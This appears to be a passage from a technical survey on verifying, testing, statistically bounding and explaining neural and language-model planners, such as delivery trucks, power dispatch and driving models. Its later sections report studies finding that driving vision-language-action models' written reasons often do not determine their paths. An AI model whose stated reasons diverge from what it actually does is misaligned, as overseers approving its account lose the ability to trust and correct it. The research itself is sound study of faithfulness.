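The most mature tools check only individual decisions, as *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) explains. The Reluplex proofs for ACAS Xu did this. Suppose a network controls a truck that must cross a bridge that can carry only two packages. The truck starts empty and loads one package at a time. The network unloads a package whenever the truck holds three to six, but would send it onto the bridge with seven or more. A check of individual decisions would report the dangerous choice at seven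 packages, even though the truck can never hold that many.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, use a method that takes the history into account. It puts states into groups and treats each group as one state:

1. The first grouping might separate loads of up to two packages from all larger loads.
2. For each pair of groups, a solver checks whether the network could choose an action in some state of the first group that leads to the second.
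3. The truck can go from two packages to three, and the larger group contains a state (seven packages) in which it would drive onto the bridge. The method has therefore found a possible path to an unsafe state.
4. It then follows the path from a real start state. With three packages the network unloads instead of driving, so this path is not real.
5. The method splits the larger group at seven packages and repeats the check. No state with three to six packages leads to seven, so the policy is safe.

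Each solver query in step 2 contains only one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking, the usual alternative, needs a copy for every step of the path. Vinzent and colleagues prove that, because the number of states is finite, their method always ends with either a proof of safety or a real unsafe path, but it may take a very long time.

With a limit of 12 hours per policy, the method proved 14 of 27 policies safe, found an unsafe path for six and left seven undecided. The general-purpose verification tool nuXmv proved none of them safe, although it was sometimes faster at finding unsafe paths. The table shows how the time grew for one type of policy that stacks blocks. Each network had two hidden layers.

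| Blocks | 16 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 6 | 4 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 8 | 8 hours | undecided after 12 hours |

A language model has billions of parameters, far too many for this method to verify. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method also needs the network's weights and a formal model of the problem. Users of commercial language models usually cannot see the weights.

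Later work has made the method more general, but the networks it handles are not much larger. Many policies use a mask to rule out actions whose preconditions fail, which complicates the proof. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) speeds up verification with such a mask by several orders of magnitude over a basic version. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) adds chance events, such as a block slipping onto the table, and computes bounds on the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state from any allowed start.

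The method finished on 16 of 32 policies. For one of them, it proved that this probability lies between 17% and 19%. For ten others, the probability was at least 95%, so those policies were clearly unsafe in the worst case. For another ten policies, the method could only narrow the probability to between 10% and 100% before it ran out of time or memory.

### Testing a policy

When engineers cannot prove that a policy is safe, they can run it from many start states and look for failures. Perspicuous Computing lists testing alongside verification and safeguards during operation. Testing needs only a simulator and a network that runs, so it works for networks of any size. However, it cannot prove that an untested start state is safe.

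A failed test doesn't always mean the policy made a mistake. If a test starts the truck on the bridge with three packages, the state is already unsafe and no policy could have avoided it. Before retraining a network, engineers need to find out whether another choice would have prevented the failure. They can sometimes do this by using a classical planner to search for a safe plan from the same starting state.

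### What if the formal model is wrong?

The main objection to all these checks is that they are only as good as the rules they use. A validator will accept a plan to drive a truck across a closed bridge if its rules omit the closure. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover missing rules, errors in the task description, or failures of perception and execution.

For example, in a robot-arm demonstration, Fan and colleagues gave a stacking task to a classical planner that used PDDL2, an older version of the language without safety rules of this kind. Its plan stacked the blocks in an order that would have caused a collision, and a similar sequence did cause one on a real arm. The planner solved the problem it was given, and the collision occurred because that problem lacked a rule, although Fan and colleagues present the result as an advantage of their trained model.

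The risk is greater if a language model translates instructions into formal rules. Several experiments give some idea of how often this goes wrong, though none measures errors in safety rules alone. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), language models write the PDDL and a solver finds the plan. On the PlanBench planning benchmark, this approach solved 91.6% of problems with GPT-5-mini, compared with 76.6% when the model planned by itself, and 89.7% with Gemini-2.5-flash, compared with 74.7%. A correct solver does not break the rules it receives, so most of the failures, which made up 8% to 10% of problems, probably come from faulty PDDL or from a solver that found no plan. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four sets and over 90% in the fourth.

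These success rates could miss some errors, because a wrong rule does not always change the plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses a planner to check whether generated PDDL is executable. Running the translated file is not enough to find these errors, because a file that leaves out a safety rule can still be executable and may even be easier to solve.

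Fan and colleagues also tested the trained model on problems written in ordinary language instead of PDDL. The share of valid plans fell from 95.5% to 84.0%, and the share that broke a safety rule rose from 0.5% to 4.0%. They had trained the model only on PDDL, so some of this difference may come from the unfamiliar format. A validator with the original rules could still catch the violations in this test, but it could not have checked the plans if the rules had existed only in ordinary language.

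Not every translation error is dangerous. In SafeInferCom, the model translates its reasoning into a formal plan before each check. Xu and colleagues compared 128 of these plans with their own reading of the reasoning and found that 87.5% matched. An error in this translation can lead to misleading feedback, but it can't let an invalid plan through, because the program returns the same plan that VAL checked. An error in the rules is more serious because it affects the check itself.

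### Checking the rules and measuring the world

One reply to the objection is that engineers can test the rules before using them. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) describes a way to do this with an ordinary planner. Suppose the truck must never drive with its doors open. The engineer has the planner search for a plan that delivers the package but includes driving with the doors open. If the planner finds one, the rules allow something they should forbid, and the engineer can add "doors are closed" to the preconditions for driving. If the planner proves that no such plan exists, every plan for this goal keeps the doors closed while driving.

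This method finds only the mistakes the engineer thinks to look for. If the model has no fact about doors, nobody can state a rule about them. But a person can review the rules for a fleet of trucks once and then use them for thousands of plans. Translating a new set of rules for every instruction would require a new review each time.

Some effects are too complicated to write as rules, such as the result of an electroplating step at a given temperature. *A Lazy Approach to Neural Numerical Planning with Control Parameters* (Heesch, Cimatti and colleagues, 2024) uses networks to predict these effects. A solver proposes a rough plan, and the program runs the networks to check whether any machine settings would produce the required results. If not, the solver rules out that attempt and looks for another plan. Any plan the method returns is correct according to the networks, but the method can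 miss plans that exist. A wrong prediction could still make a bad plan look valid.

The facts about the current state can also be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' robot-arm demonstration, a vision-language model described the initial state from a photograph. If it had got a block's position wrong, VAL could have accepted a plan that would not have worked on the real table.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) checks plans by measuring the preconditions of every irreversible action just before the robot carries it out. The paper proves that, with this check, a planner's false belief or report cannot trigger such an action when its preconditions do not hold. The proof makes no assumptions about the planner, but it assumes that the sensors are correct and that nothing changes between the measurement and the start of the action. Engineers therefore have to test the sensors instead of verifying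 a large network. The robot can still attempt a reversible action because of a false belief, which wastes time but does no lasting damage under the paper's assumptions.

These measurements cannot reveal a precondition missing from the rules or show that the robot will carry out an allowed action safely. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that a valid plan can still lead to unsafe movements or to contact errors from which a robot cannot recover. For example, the step "pick up the glass" can satisfy every symbolic rule even if the gripper crushes the glass, so engineers also need limits on the gripper's force and motion.

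## What does a statistical guarantee promise?

Symbolic rules may not cover how hard a gripper squeezes a glass, but an engineer can have the robot pick up 1,000 glasses and count the broken ones. Such a test supports a claim about how often failures happen. The strength of that claim depends on the number of trials and how closely they resemble real use.

### A million tests without a failure

If a planner fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. A planner that fails more often is even less likely to pass them all, so n successes give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons. After 50 operations without a certain complication, for example, its risk could still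 be 6%.

A million trials without a failure give a limit of 3 in a million, but aviation's target is much stricter. Each failure that could cause a fatal accident may occur at most once per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this target from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, assuming that 100 different failures could each cause one. The European Union's aviation regulator plans to apply the target to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. If each trial is one hour of simulated flight, a million trials without a failure leave the limit 3,000 times too high. Reaching the target would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of flying without a failure. A simulator can run many flights at once, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator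 is.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many trials, while showing a tenfold lower failure rate takes ten times as many. A single failure in n trials raises the 95% limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. For the quadcopter that collided in seven of a million simulated flights, the limit is about 13 in a million. If engineers retrain the network after a failure, they must start counting again because it is a new network.

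The trials also have to be new to the network. Zhang and colleagues worked out how many samples would support a guarantee if the same samples also served for training. For a controller that is a weighted sum of m fixed functions, and that satisfies the constraints on all N training samples, it is enough that:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (m − 1 + ln(1/β))

Here ε is the allowed failure rate and β is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 weights, a failure rate of 1% and β at one in a million, N is about 203,000. About 1,400 fresh trials without a failure would support the same claim. Success on the training samples is weaker evidence because training can fit the weights to them, and more weights make it weaker still. For neural networks, the formula uses the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of functions can fit. A VC dimension of 10,000 would require about 28 million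 samples, with the constraints satisfied on every one.

### Split conformal prediction

In a test, the engineer fixes what counts as a failure and measures how often it happens. In conformal prediction, the engineer fixes how often failures may happen, and the data determine the limit. Suppose a delivery robot predicts where a pedestrian will walk and needs a safety margin that is too small in at most a fraction α of encounters. The "split" version keeps the data for this separate from the training data:

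1. Record n encounters that played no part in training the predictor.
2. Give each encounter a score, here the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use that score as the margin around the next prediction.

The coverage statement is then:

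P(new score ≤ k-th smallest calibration score) ≥ 1 − α

With 19 encounters and α = 10%, the rank is 18. The new encounter brings the total to 20, and its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It exceeds the margin only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. This argument works for any predictor, but a bad one produces large scores and therefore a large margin.

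For 99.9% coverage, the rank is ⌈0.999(n + 1)⌉. With 998 encounters the rank is 999, but there are only 998 scores. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) defines the margin as infinite in such cases. A usable margin therefore requires at least 999 encounters, and with exactly 999 it equals the largest recorded error. Matching the aviation figure, a coverage of 1 − 10⁻⁹, would take almost a billion encounters.

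The 99.9% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. An unlucky set contains only small errors, so it gives too small a margin, which is then used for every later encounter. Binny and Dixit therefore use a version of the guarantee that holds for one fixed set with a chosen confidence. For 999 encounters and 95% confidence, it gives coverage of 99.7%. The surgeons' rule gives the same figure, because no error exceeded the margin in 999 trials and the failure rate is therefore at most about 3/999.

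### Exchangeable cases and the case at hand

The argument about ranks requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging source meet this condition. If an engineer calibrates in summer and uses the margin on icy pavements in winter, the new score is more likely to rank near the top, and the actual coverage may be far below the stated level.

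Even when the cases are exchangeable, the coverage is an average over them. Suppose one day in 20 is stormy. A margin that holds on every calm day and fails on every stormy one has 95% coverage, but an operator who sees a storm should not rely on it.

### Tighter optimality gaps, with less certainty

Conformal prediction can also narrow a certified optimality gap. In dispatch, the best cost must lie between the dual bound and the cost of the network's plan, but that interval is often much wider than necessary. In *Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence through Conformal Prediction*, Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025) measured where in the interval the best cost usually lies.

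In the earlier example of the two-generator grid, a plan costing 1,410 had a dual bound of 1,396. Suppose that in 90% of similar cases, the best cost was no more than 8 below the plan's cost. The interval for the best cost then shrinks from 1,396–1,410 to 1,402–1,410. The best plan actually costs 1,400, so this is one of the 10% of cases in which the narrower interval is wrong, and the operator cannot tell this from the interval.

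Li and colleagues' method builds four candidate intervals, in which each end is either the dual bound or the plan's cost, shifted by a typical error. It widens or narrows each candidate until it covers the best cost in the required share of calibration cases, then keeps the one that is narrowest on average. It then cuts off anything outside the certified interval, which loses no coverage because the best cost always lies inside that interval.

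The tests covered economic dispatch for three grids and used 5,000 calibration cases that a solver had to solve exactly. The table shows the average interval width as a percentage of the best cost.

| Grid | Certified (100%) | 97.5% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 nodes | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 118 nodes | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 1,354 nodes | 3.95 | 1.21 | 1.04 |

At the 90% target, the intervals were 2.2 to 3.8 times narrower, and they contained the best cost in 89.7% to 90.3% of the test cases. The largest improvement, on the 1,354-node grid, is also the least certain, because the certified width varied greatly among ten random splits of the data. Li and colleagues attribute the planning network's poor average accuracy on that grid mainly to one split. On the 118-node grid, ordinary split conformal prediction applied to the plan's cost did practically as well as the new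 method. Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees only about 88% coverage for a target of 90%, because choosing the narrowest of four intervals after looking at the calibration data favours intervals that are narrow by luck.

The first version of the method showed how misleading an average can be. On the largest grid, its shortened intervals contained the best cost in only about half of the 5% of cases where the certified intervals were narrowest. This happened because it removed the same amount from every interval, which left little or nothing of the narrow ones. The operator would have been misled most often where the networks had done best. The final version sets a minimum width and leaves an interval unchanged if it is already narrower than that.

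Operators could use these intervals to decide when to stop a solver, since solvers often find a good plan early and spend the remaining time proving that it is good. At 288 dispatches a day, about 29 of the 90% intervals would be wrong. Giving up certainty is reasonable here because a wrong interval doesn't make the plan infeasible. Some errors are harmless because the plan is better than the interval suggests, and the others cost money.

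### Conformal margins in motion planning

A wrong interval can cause a collision if a vehicle uses it as a safety margin. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal margins in a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to get past two moving obstacles. A learned predictor forecast the obstacles' paths, and a model predictive controller had to keep the vehicle clear of every position within the margin. Each run's score was its largest scaled prediction error over all moments and both obstacles. The 90% target therefore applied to whole runs, and the errors within a run did not have to be independent.

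Rahaman and colleagues then changed the conditions in ten stages. The obstacles moved slightly faster than in the calibration runs and headed for points progressively further to the side. With the old margins, coverage failed, and a vehicle that planned only at the start often collided. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions even where coverage got worse, so a low collision rate does not show that the margins are right.

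Their remedy first measures the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short period. A generative model then produces synthetic prediction errors typical of that speed, and the program calibrates on them. This alone did not prevent all violations, but when they added an allowance for the difference between synthetic and real errors, coverage met the 90% target in all ten conditions, with almost no collisions. The generative model had not been trained on five of the conditions, though four of those lay between conditions it had been trained on.

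The guarantee holds only if the allowance is at least as large as the true difference. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that difference from a few runs under the new conditions, or from similar conditions if they have none, and they acknowledge that nobody can know it without prior information. The controller must also find a feasible plan at every step. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors, computing each step took less than half a second. They consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated vehicle moved in steps of an eighth of a second, so a computation that took close to half a second would be too slow.

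### When the planner changes the data

The obstacles in that experiment did not react to the vehicle's new margins, although real pedestrians would, and Rahaman and colleagues leave such reactions to future work. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of people crossing in front of a slow car. Data on their behaviour are not exchangeable with data from when the car accelerates. A smaller margin lets the car drive closer, which changes how pedestrians behave, so the scores used to set the margin no longer apply. Recalibrating with the new behaviour changes the margin, which changes the driving again. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for groups of robots that update their margins.

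Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly until the margin stops changing, and prove that this happens if the reactions are weak enough. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every round before that. They add an allowance to the calibrated margin:

next margin = calibrated margin + β × (largest change in the car's commands)

The constant β limits how far a change in the commands can move the pedestrian. In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the version with an allowance for this movement kept the pedestrian within the predicted region in at least the required 90% of runs. Coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds when the region was recalibrated without the allowance, and it also fell almost to zero with a margin fixed at the start. These failures are extreme partly because the predictor was designed to ignore the pedestrian's reaction to the car.

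In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others, and no method led to a collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour. The allowance still limited how quickly the margin could shrink. The margin started at 8 metres, and the next was 3.8 metres, although the first calibration supported about 1.3 metres. After five rounds, the margin was about 1 metre.

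The weak point of the guarantee is β. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues can calculate it for a simulated pedestrian whose equations they wrote. For real pedestrians, engineers would have to estimate β, and the guarantee would depend on that estimate.

### What adaptive versions guarantee

Adaptive conformal prediction does not need exchangeable cases. It enlarges the margin after each miss and shrinks it after each success. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this method when a test detects that the old calibration data no longer match the new observations.

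For a target of 10% misses, a simple rule adds 9 cm to the margin after a miss and removes 1 cm after a success. If the margin always stays between 0 and 2 metres, the increases and decreases over 10,000 predictions must cancel to within 2 metres, so the number of misses must lie between 980 and 1,020. This holds whatever the pedestrians do, because it follows from the arithmetic of the rule.

However, the guarantee covers only the average over time. In 100 predictions, the same rule allows up to 30 misses, and 20 of them could come in a row. The rule also reacts only after a miss. This may be acceptable for a forecast of electricity demand, where the operator can correct a small error five minutes later, but a car may crash before it can correct an error.

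### Statistics or proof?

A proof and a statistical bound can give very different figures for the same network without contradicting each other. On the 118-node grid, the worst line overload that Venzke and colleagues proved possible was almost 33 times the worst in 100,000 sampled demands. If all those demands had been fresh and independent, the samples would support 95% confidence that at most 3 in 100,000 demands from the same source cause an overload larger than the worst sampled. Only the proof limits how large such an overload could be, and it does not show how often one occurs.

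The assumptions also differ in how easily an operator can check them. A program can immediately check whether today's demand is in the set of inputs that a proof covers. For a learned controller, the model of the machine and the limit on disturbances are harder to check. Conformal prediction needs no such model, but an operator can't tell from a single case that the source of the data has changed. The operator has to wait for a series of unusual errors, some of which may already have done damage.

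The number of calibration cases a statistical guarantee needs depends on the failure rate, not the network's size, so these guarantees are possible even for planners too large to verify. For each case, somebody has to find out the right answer or wait to see the outcome. A 99% bound needs only 99 cases, so statistical guarantees suit errors that are fairly common and that an operator can correct. For failures that may happen only once in a billion hours, collecting enough cases is usually impossible, and engineers need a proof or a separate safeguard.

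Many systems need both a statistical guarantee and a proof. Rahaman and colleagues' planner uses statistics to set a margin around the obstacles' predicted positions, and its controller treats staying outside that margin as a hard constraint. The combined guarantee is still only 90%. A more rigorous proof about the controller would not raise it, because the remaining 10% comes from the predictions of what the obstacles will do.

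## What do explanations of a finished plan tell its user?

Even when a plan comes with a bound on its cost or failure rate, the operator may want to know why generator B is running. An explanation can refer to the problem (generator A is at its limit) or to the network (its output for B rose because one district reported high demand). An explanation that refers to the network can be false even when the plan is perfect, because it describes a computation the operator cannot see.

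Most methods for finding either kind of reason are separate from the optimiser and construct a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made after the plan is finished. Such an explanation may sound plausible without being faithful, which would require it to report what determined the plan.

### Reasons from the problem

A shadow price is the change in the lowest possible cost when a constraint changes by one unit. In the two-generator grid with a demand of 100 MW, one more megawatt of demand would raise the cost by 30, because A is full and only B can supply it. One more megawatt of capacity at A would lower the cost by 20, the difference between the two generators' costs per megawatt. Using less of B has no shadow price, because it would leave demand unmet. Shadow prices are the dual weights that give the highest lower bound on cost, so a solver for linear problems usually supplies them along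 with the plan.

Each price holds only within a range. Between 80 and 160 MW, another megawatt costs 30, and below 80 MW it costs 10. At exactly 80 MW, one more megawatt costs 30 but one fewer saves only 10, so there is no single price.

The prices that a network predicts for a certificate can prove that a plan is good but still explain the plan incorrectly. For example, a predicted price of 28 certifies the best plan to within 3%. But another megawatt costs 30, and at a price of 28, B would not be worth running.

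Even correct prices may not help a person much. Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Framework for Data-driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* that optimality certificates are typically as hard to understand as the plan itself, so they do not count as explanations. There are exceptions, such as picking the ten cheapest items from a list, where the cost of the tenth explains every choice. But on a grid with thousands of nodes, an operator would get thousands of prices.

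On/off decisions need a different kind of answer, because a switch cannot change by a small amount. In the three-generator grid, an operator might ask why C is off. A solver can force C on and solve the problem again. The cost rises from 1,900 to 2,100, so running C would cost at least 200 more.

### Why not a different route?

An answer that compares the plan with a particular alternative is a contrastive explanation. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteExplainer*, developed a method that produces such explanations for routes. When a user asks why the vehicle went to one stop and not another, the program takes these steps:

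1. Keep the route as it was up to that point.
2. Send the vehicle to the user's alternative stop next.
3. Have a solver find the best way to complete the route from there.
4. Compare the two routes, including their travel times and how many of the remaining stops they reach.

A small network also labels each leg of both routes by its apparent purpose, such as keeping the route short or meeting a deadline. To produce the training labels, a solver plans the rest of the route again without deadlines. If the next leg stays the same, its label is "route length". Otherwise, it is "time window". The language model GPT-4 then turns the comparison into text.

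The labelling network scored about 84% to 95% on three of four problem types and 67% to 79% on the fourth, on a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight. It labelled 10,000 routes in at most three seconds, while solvers mostly needed minutes. The only test of the full explanations was one tour of Kyoto, in which a tourist asks why the route goes from Fushimi Inari Shrine to Ginkaku-ji and not to Kiyomizu-dera. The program's explanation was that going to Kiyomizu-dera instead would mean missing another sight.

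This explains the routing problem, not how the network chose its route. A neural route builder may have chosen a leg because of the map's orientation, and the program would still label it "time window" if a deadline could account for it. But the comparison can expose a poor route if the forced alternative reaches the same stops and is shorter than the network's route. The user needs to have an alternative in mind, which Aigner and colleagues consider unlikely in complex problems.

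### Which inputs moved the output?

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on the output. Suppose the demand of 100 MW consists of 60 MW in the north and 40 MW in the south, and a network correctly sets A's output to the total demand, up to A's limit of 80 MW. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much A's output changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient is zero for both districts because A is at its limit, even though A would not be running without their demand.

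Two common methods avoid this by comparing the input with a baseline, such as zero demand:

- **Integrated gradients** raises both demands together and adds up the change that each causes along the way. A reaches its limit when both districts are at 80% of their demand, so the north gets a score of 48 and the south 32.
- **Shapley values** average over the orders in which the districts could be added. The north contributes 60 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is 50. The south's score is the average of 40 and 20, which is 30.

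Both sets of scores are correct and add up to 80, but they divide the credit differently. The choice of baseline affects the scores even more. If the baseline is an ordinary day with 54 MW in the north and 36 MW in the south, A is at its limit from the start and both methods give both districts a score of zero. The operator could not tell from any of these scores that A is cheaper than B or that A has a limit.

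An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose values are enough to fix the decision, whatever values the other inputs take, and a program can prove that they are enough. For example, demand might vary between 40 and 80 MW in the north and between 20 and 60 MW in the south. If the north needs 60 MW, the total is at least 80 MW and A runs at its limit, so "the north needs 60 MW" is a complete explanation. So is "the south needs 40 MW". An explanation is minimal if removing any input would make it insufficient, and one decision can have several minimal explanations.

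To find a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, a program starts with all the inputs and tries to drop them one at a time. After each removal, a verifier searches for values of the dropped inputs that would change the decision. If it finds any, the program puts back the input it just dropped.

The result depends on the allowed ranges. If demand in the south could fall to 10 MW, the north's 60 MW would no longer be enough. *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI* (Falconmore, 2022) calls such explanations optimal robust explanations when they hold for all changes within a stated range and minimise a measure such as the number of inputs used. The thesis tested them mainly on networks that classify short texts such as film reviews, using existing neural network verifiers. Explanations grew as the range widened, and some computations reached a two-hour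 limit. The method could also repair explanations from Anchors, a faster tool that does not prove its explanations sufficient, by adding the missing words.

### Explaining a sequence of decisions

An explanation of a plan with many steps needs to cover all of them. In *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux give the example of a driver who must pay at a toll gate on a sunny Friday but has neither cash nor a pass. The policy directs her to a cash machine to withdraw money, then through the toll gate to her destination.

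The algorithm tries dropping one fact about the starting state at a time. It uses the rules for each action to work out what is still known before every later step, and a solver checks whether the missing facts could change the policy's choice there. Dropping "Friday" changes nothing, so it is left out of the explanation. Dropping "sunny" does not affect the trip to the cash machine, but at the machine the policy would buy a pass online if it were raining, so "sunny" has to stay. From this, a developer learns that the policy depends on the weather, which the plan alone would not have shown.

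Selvey and colleagues prove that the solver can check one decision at a time, so each query contains only one copy of the network. The number of queries is at most the number of actions times the number of facts. A simpler version that puts the whole sequence into one query was five to ten times slower.

The tests used small planning problems, such as moving balls between two rooms. With 14 balls, the plan had 41 actions and the explanation took 1,442 queries. With 15 balls, the program did not finish within four hours. For most of these ball problems, the explanation contained about a quarter of the input facts, which could still be a long list. The networks were also unusually easy to analyse, because training had removed most of their connections. Ordinary networks of the same type were too large for the solver.

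### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Engineers can also replace the network with a decision tree, which reaches each decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. They run the network on many states, record its decisions, and fit the tree to them. They then run the tree, record what the network would have done in the states the tree visits, and add those decisions to the training data. Without this second stage, a small early error could take the tree into states that its training data didn't cover.

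A good tree for the two-generator grid has one test, which is whether demand is above 80 MW. If it is, A produces 80 MW and B produces the rest. Otherwise, A produces everything. An engineer can read this rule and check each branch with simple arithmetic. A tree copied from a network that always sets A to 80 MW would have no test, and a reader would soon notice that B's output is negative when demand is below 80 MW.

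The proof applies to the tree, so it protects the user only if the tree makes the decisions. If the network still makes them, close agreement between the two may not be enough. If they agree on each decision with 99% probability and disagreements are independent, the chance of at least one disagreement in 100 steps is 63%. Replacing the network with the tree avoids this problem but may make the plans worse. A tree can also become too large for a person to read. With 20 levels of yes-or-no questions, it can have about a million endings, though a program could still check them all.

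### Choosing a plan that is easier to explain

Aigner and colleagues do not try to explain whatever plan comes out. They make explainability part of the problem, by preferring plans that resemble those used in similar situations before. For routes, the task becomes:

minimise α × travel time + (1 − α) × difference from earlier routes

The user chooses α between 0 and 1, and earlier routes count for more if the traffic was similar. The planner can then justify a route by pointing to precedents. The extra term can make an easy problem NP-hard, but on a real road network each route took at most a few seconds to compute.

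That network covered part of Chicago, with 538 junctions and 4,363 records of traffic speeds. Across 50 random situations, the fastest route already had an average explainability score of about 0.75, where 1 means as close to the precedents as any route can be. Reaching a score of 1 added less than 3% to travel time. On an artificial map of two districts joined by three bridges, reaching a score above 0.9 added about 20%.

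Favouring routes that resemble precedents added little travel time in Chicago, partly because the precedents were the fastest routes for five similar traffic situations rather than routes that drivers had chosen. Aigner and colleagues also warn that a bad definition of similarity can make the score meaningless. If the only feature is whether a route leaves the starting point, every route matches every precedent perfectly. A route can also resemble past routes and still be unusable because a bridge has closed.

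### Do planners follow the reasons they write?

Language models can write out reasons without a separate explanation method. Vision-language-action models, a type of learned planner for cars and robots, take camera images, write a short text such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then output a path or motor commands. The path may not depend on the text, even though the text looks like the most direct explanation available.

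In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing the reasons four driving models gave, before the models produced a path. In one edit, a language model rewrote the decision, for example from passing a truck on the left to passing it on the right. In another, the researchers deleted the text. They measured how far the path moved on average and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For comparison, they blanked the camera images.

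The two middle columns below give each effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. The last column shows how often, in unedited outputs, a model with a stated move to the left or right ended up on that side.

| Model and test set | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Path matched stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
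| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | about 0% | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | about 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's stated reasons usually matched its path, but rewriting them changed the path much less than deleting them did. This is probably because the model derives both the text and the path from the same images and driving instructions. If so, the text could help a passenger predict the car's next move without causing it. In Alpamayo-1.5, the content of the text had more influence on the path, but the side named in the text matched the path no more often than chance.

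These figures may make the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. The test used only the path's endpoint, so a car that moved left around a truck and then followed a bend to the right would count as contradicting itself. Blanking the cameras is also an extreme comparison. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path by about 2 metres on average, a large distance on a road. Even so, a safety investigator could not rely on any of these texts as a record of why the car acted.

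Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that a model had given as reasons from the camera images. The new text no longer mentioned those objects, so the reasons did depend on the images. But the path did not always follow the new text.

Earlier work had suggested the same. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found only minor differences in their planning scores, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and navigation route caused large drops. *Do What You Say* (2025) reports that robots' written plans are often correct and that most failures occur because the robots' actions do not follow them. A supervisor could therefore read and approve a correct plan that the robot then fails to carry out.

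Written reasoning does sometimes drive a model's actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did so in a simulated robot arm. When the instruction was wrong, supplying the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Developers therefore have to test each model separately to find out whether its reasoning drives its actions.

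A model's reasons can also be better or worse than its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was not correlated with the accuracy of the predicted paths. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and a comparison between models cannot show whether any one model bases its path on the reasons it gives.

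Developers have tried to train models to give better reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had an annotator compare two versions of Alpamayo, one with extra reinforcement learning, on 200 driving samples. The extra training often made the paths more accurate even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a second model to check whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, and the decision and path fit the justification. Using its scores as a reward raised their measure of faithfulness by 18% over training on path accuracy alone, and by 4% over training that only matched the reasons to the actions.

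Foutter and colleagues say that these checks measure consistency. They prove that a model whose path depends on its stated reasons, step by step, must pass a perfect version of the checks. The converse is false, because a model could write a consistent account while computing the path in some other way. Researchers have to intervene on the text or inside the network to find out whether the path depends on the stated reasons.

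### Do explanations help people catch bad plans?

A faithful explanation is useful only if its reader makes better decisions with it. The robotics researcher Christopher Chandler says that feedback on why a vehicle acts as it does can help users match their trust to what the vehicle can do (AIhub, *Interview with Christopher Chandler*, 2024). This is plausible, but it is an opinion, and a fluent explanation could instead make people accept a plan they would otherwise have checked.

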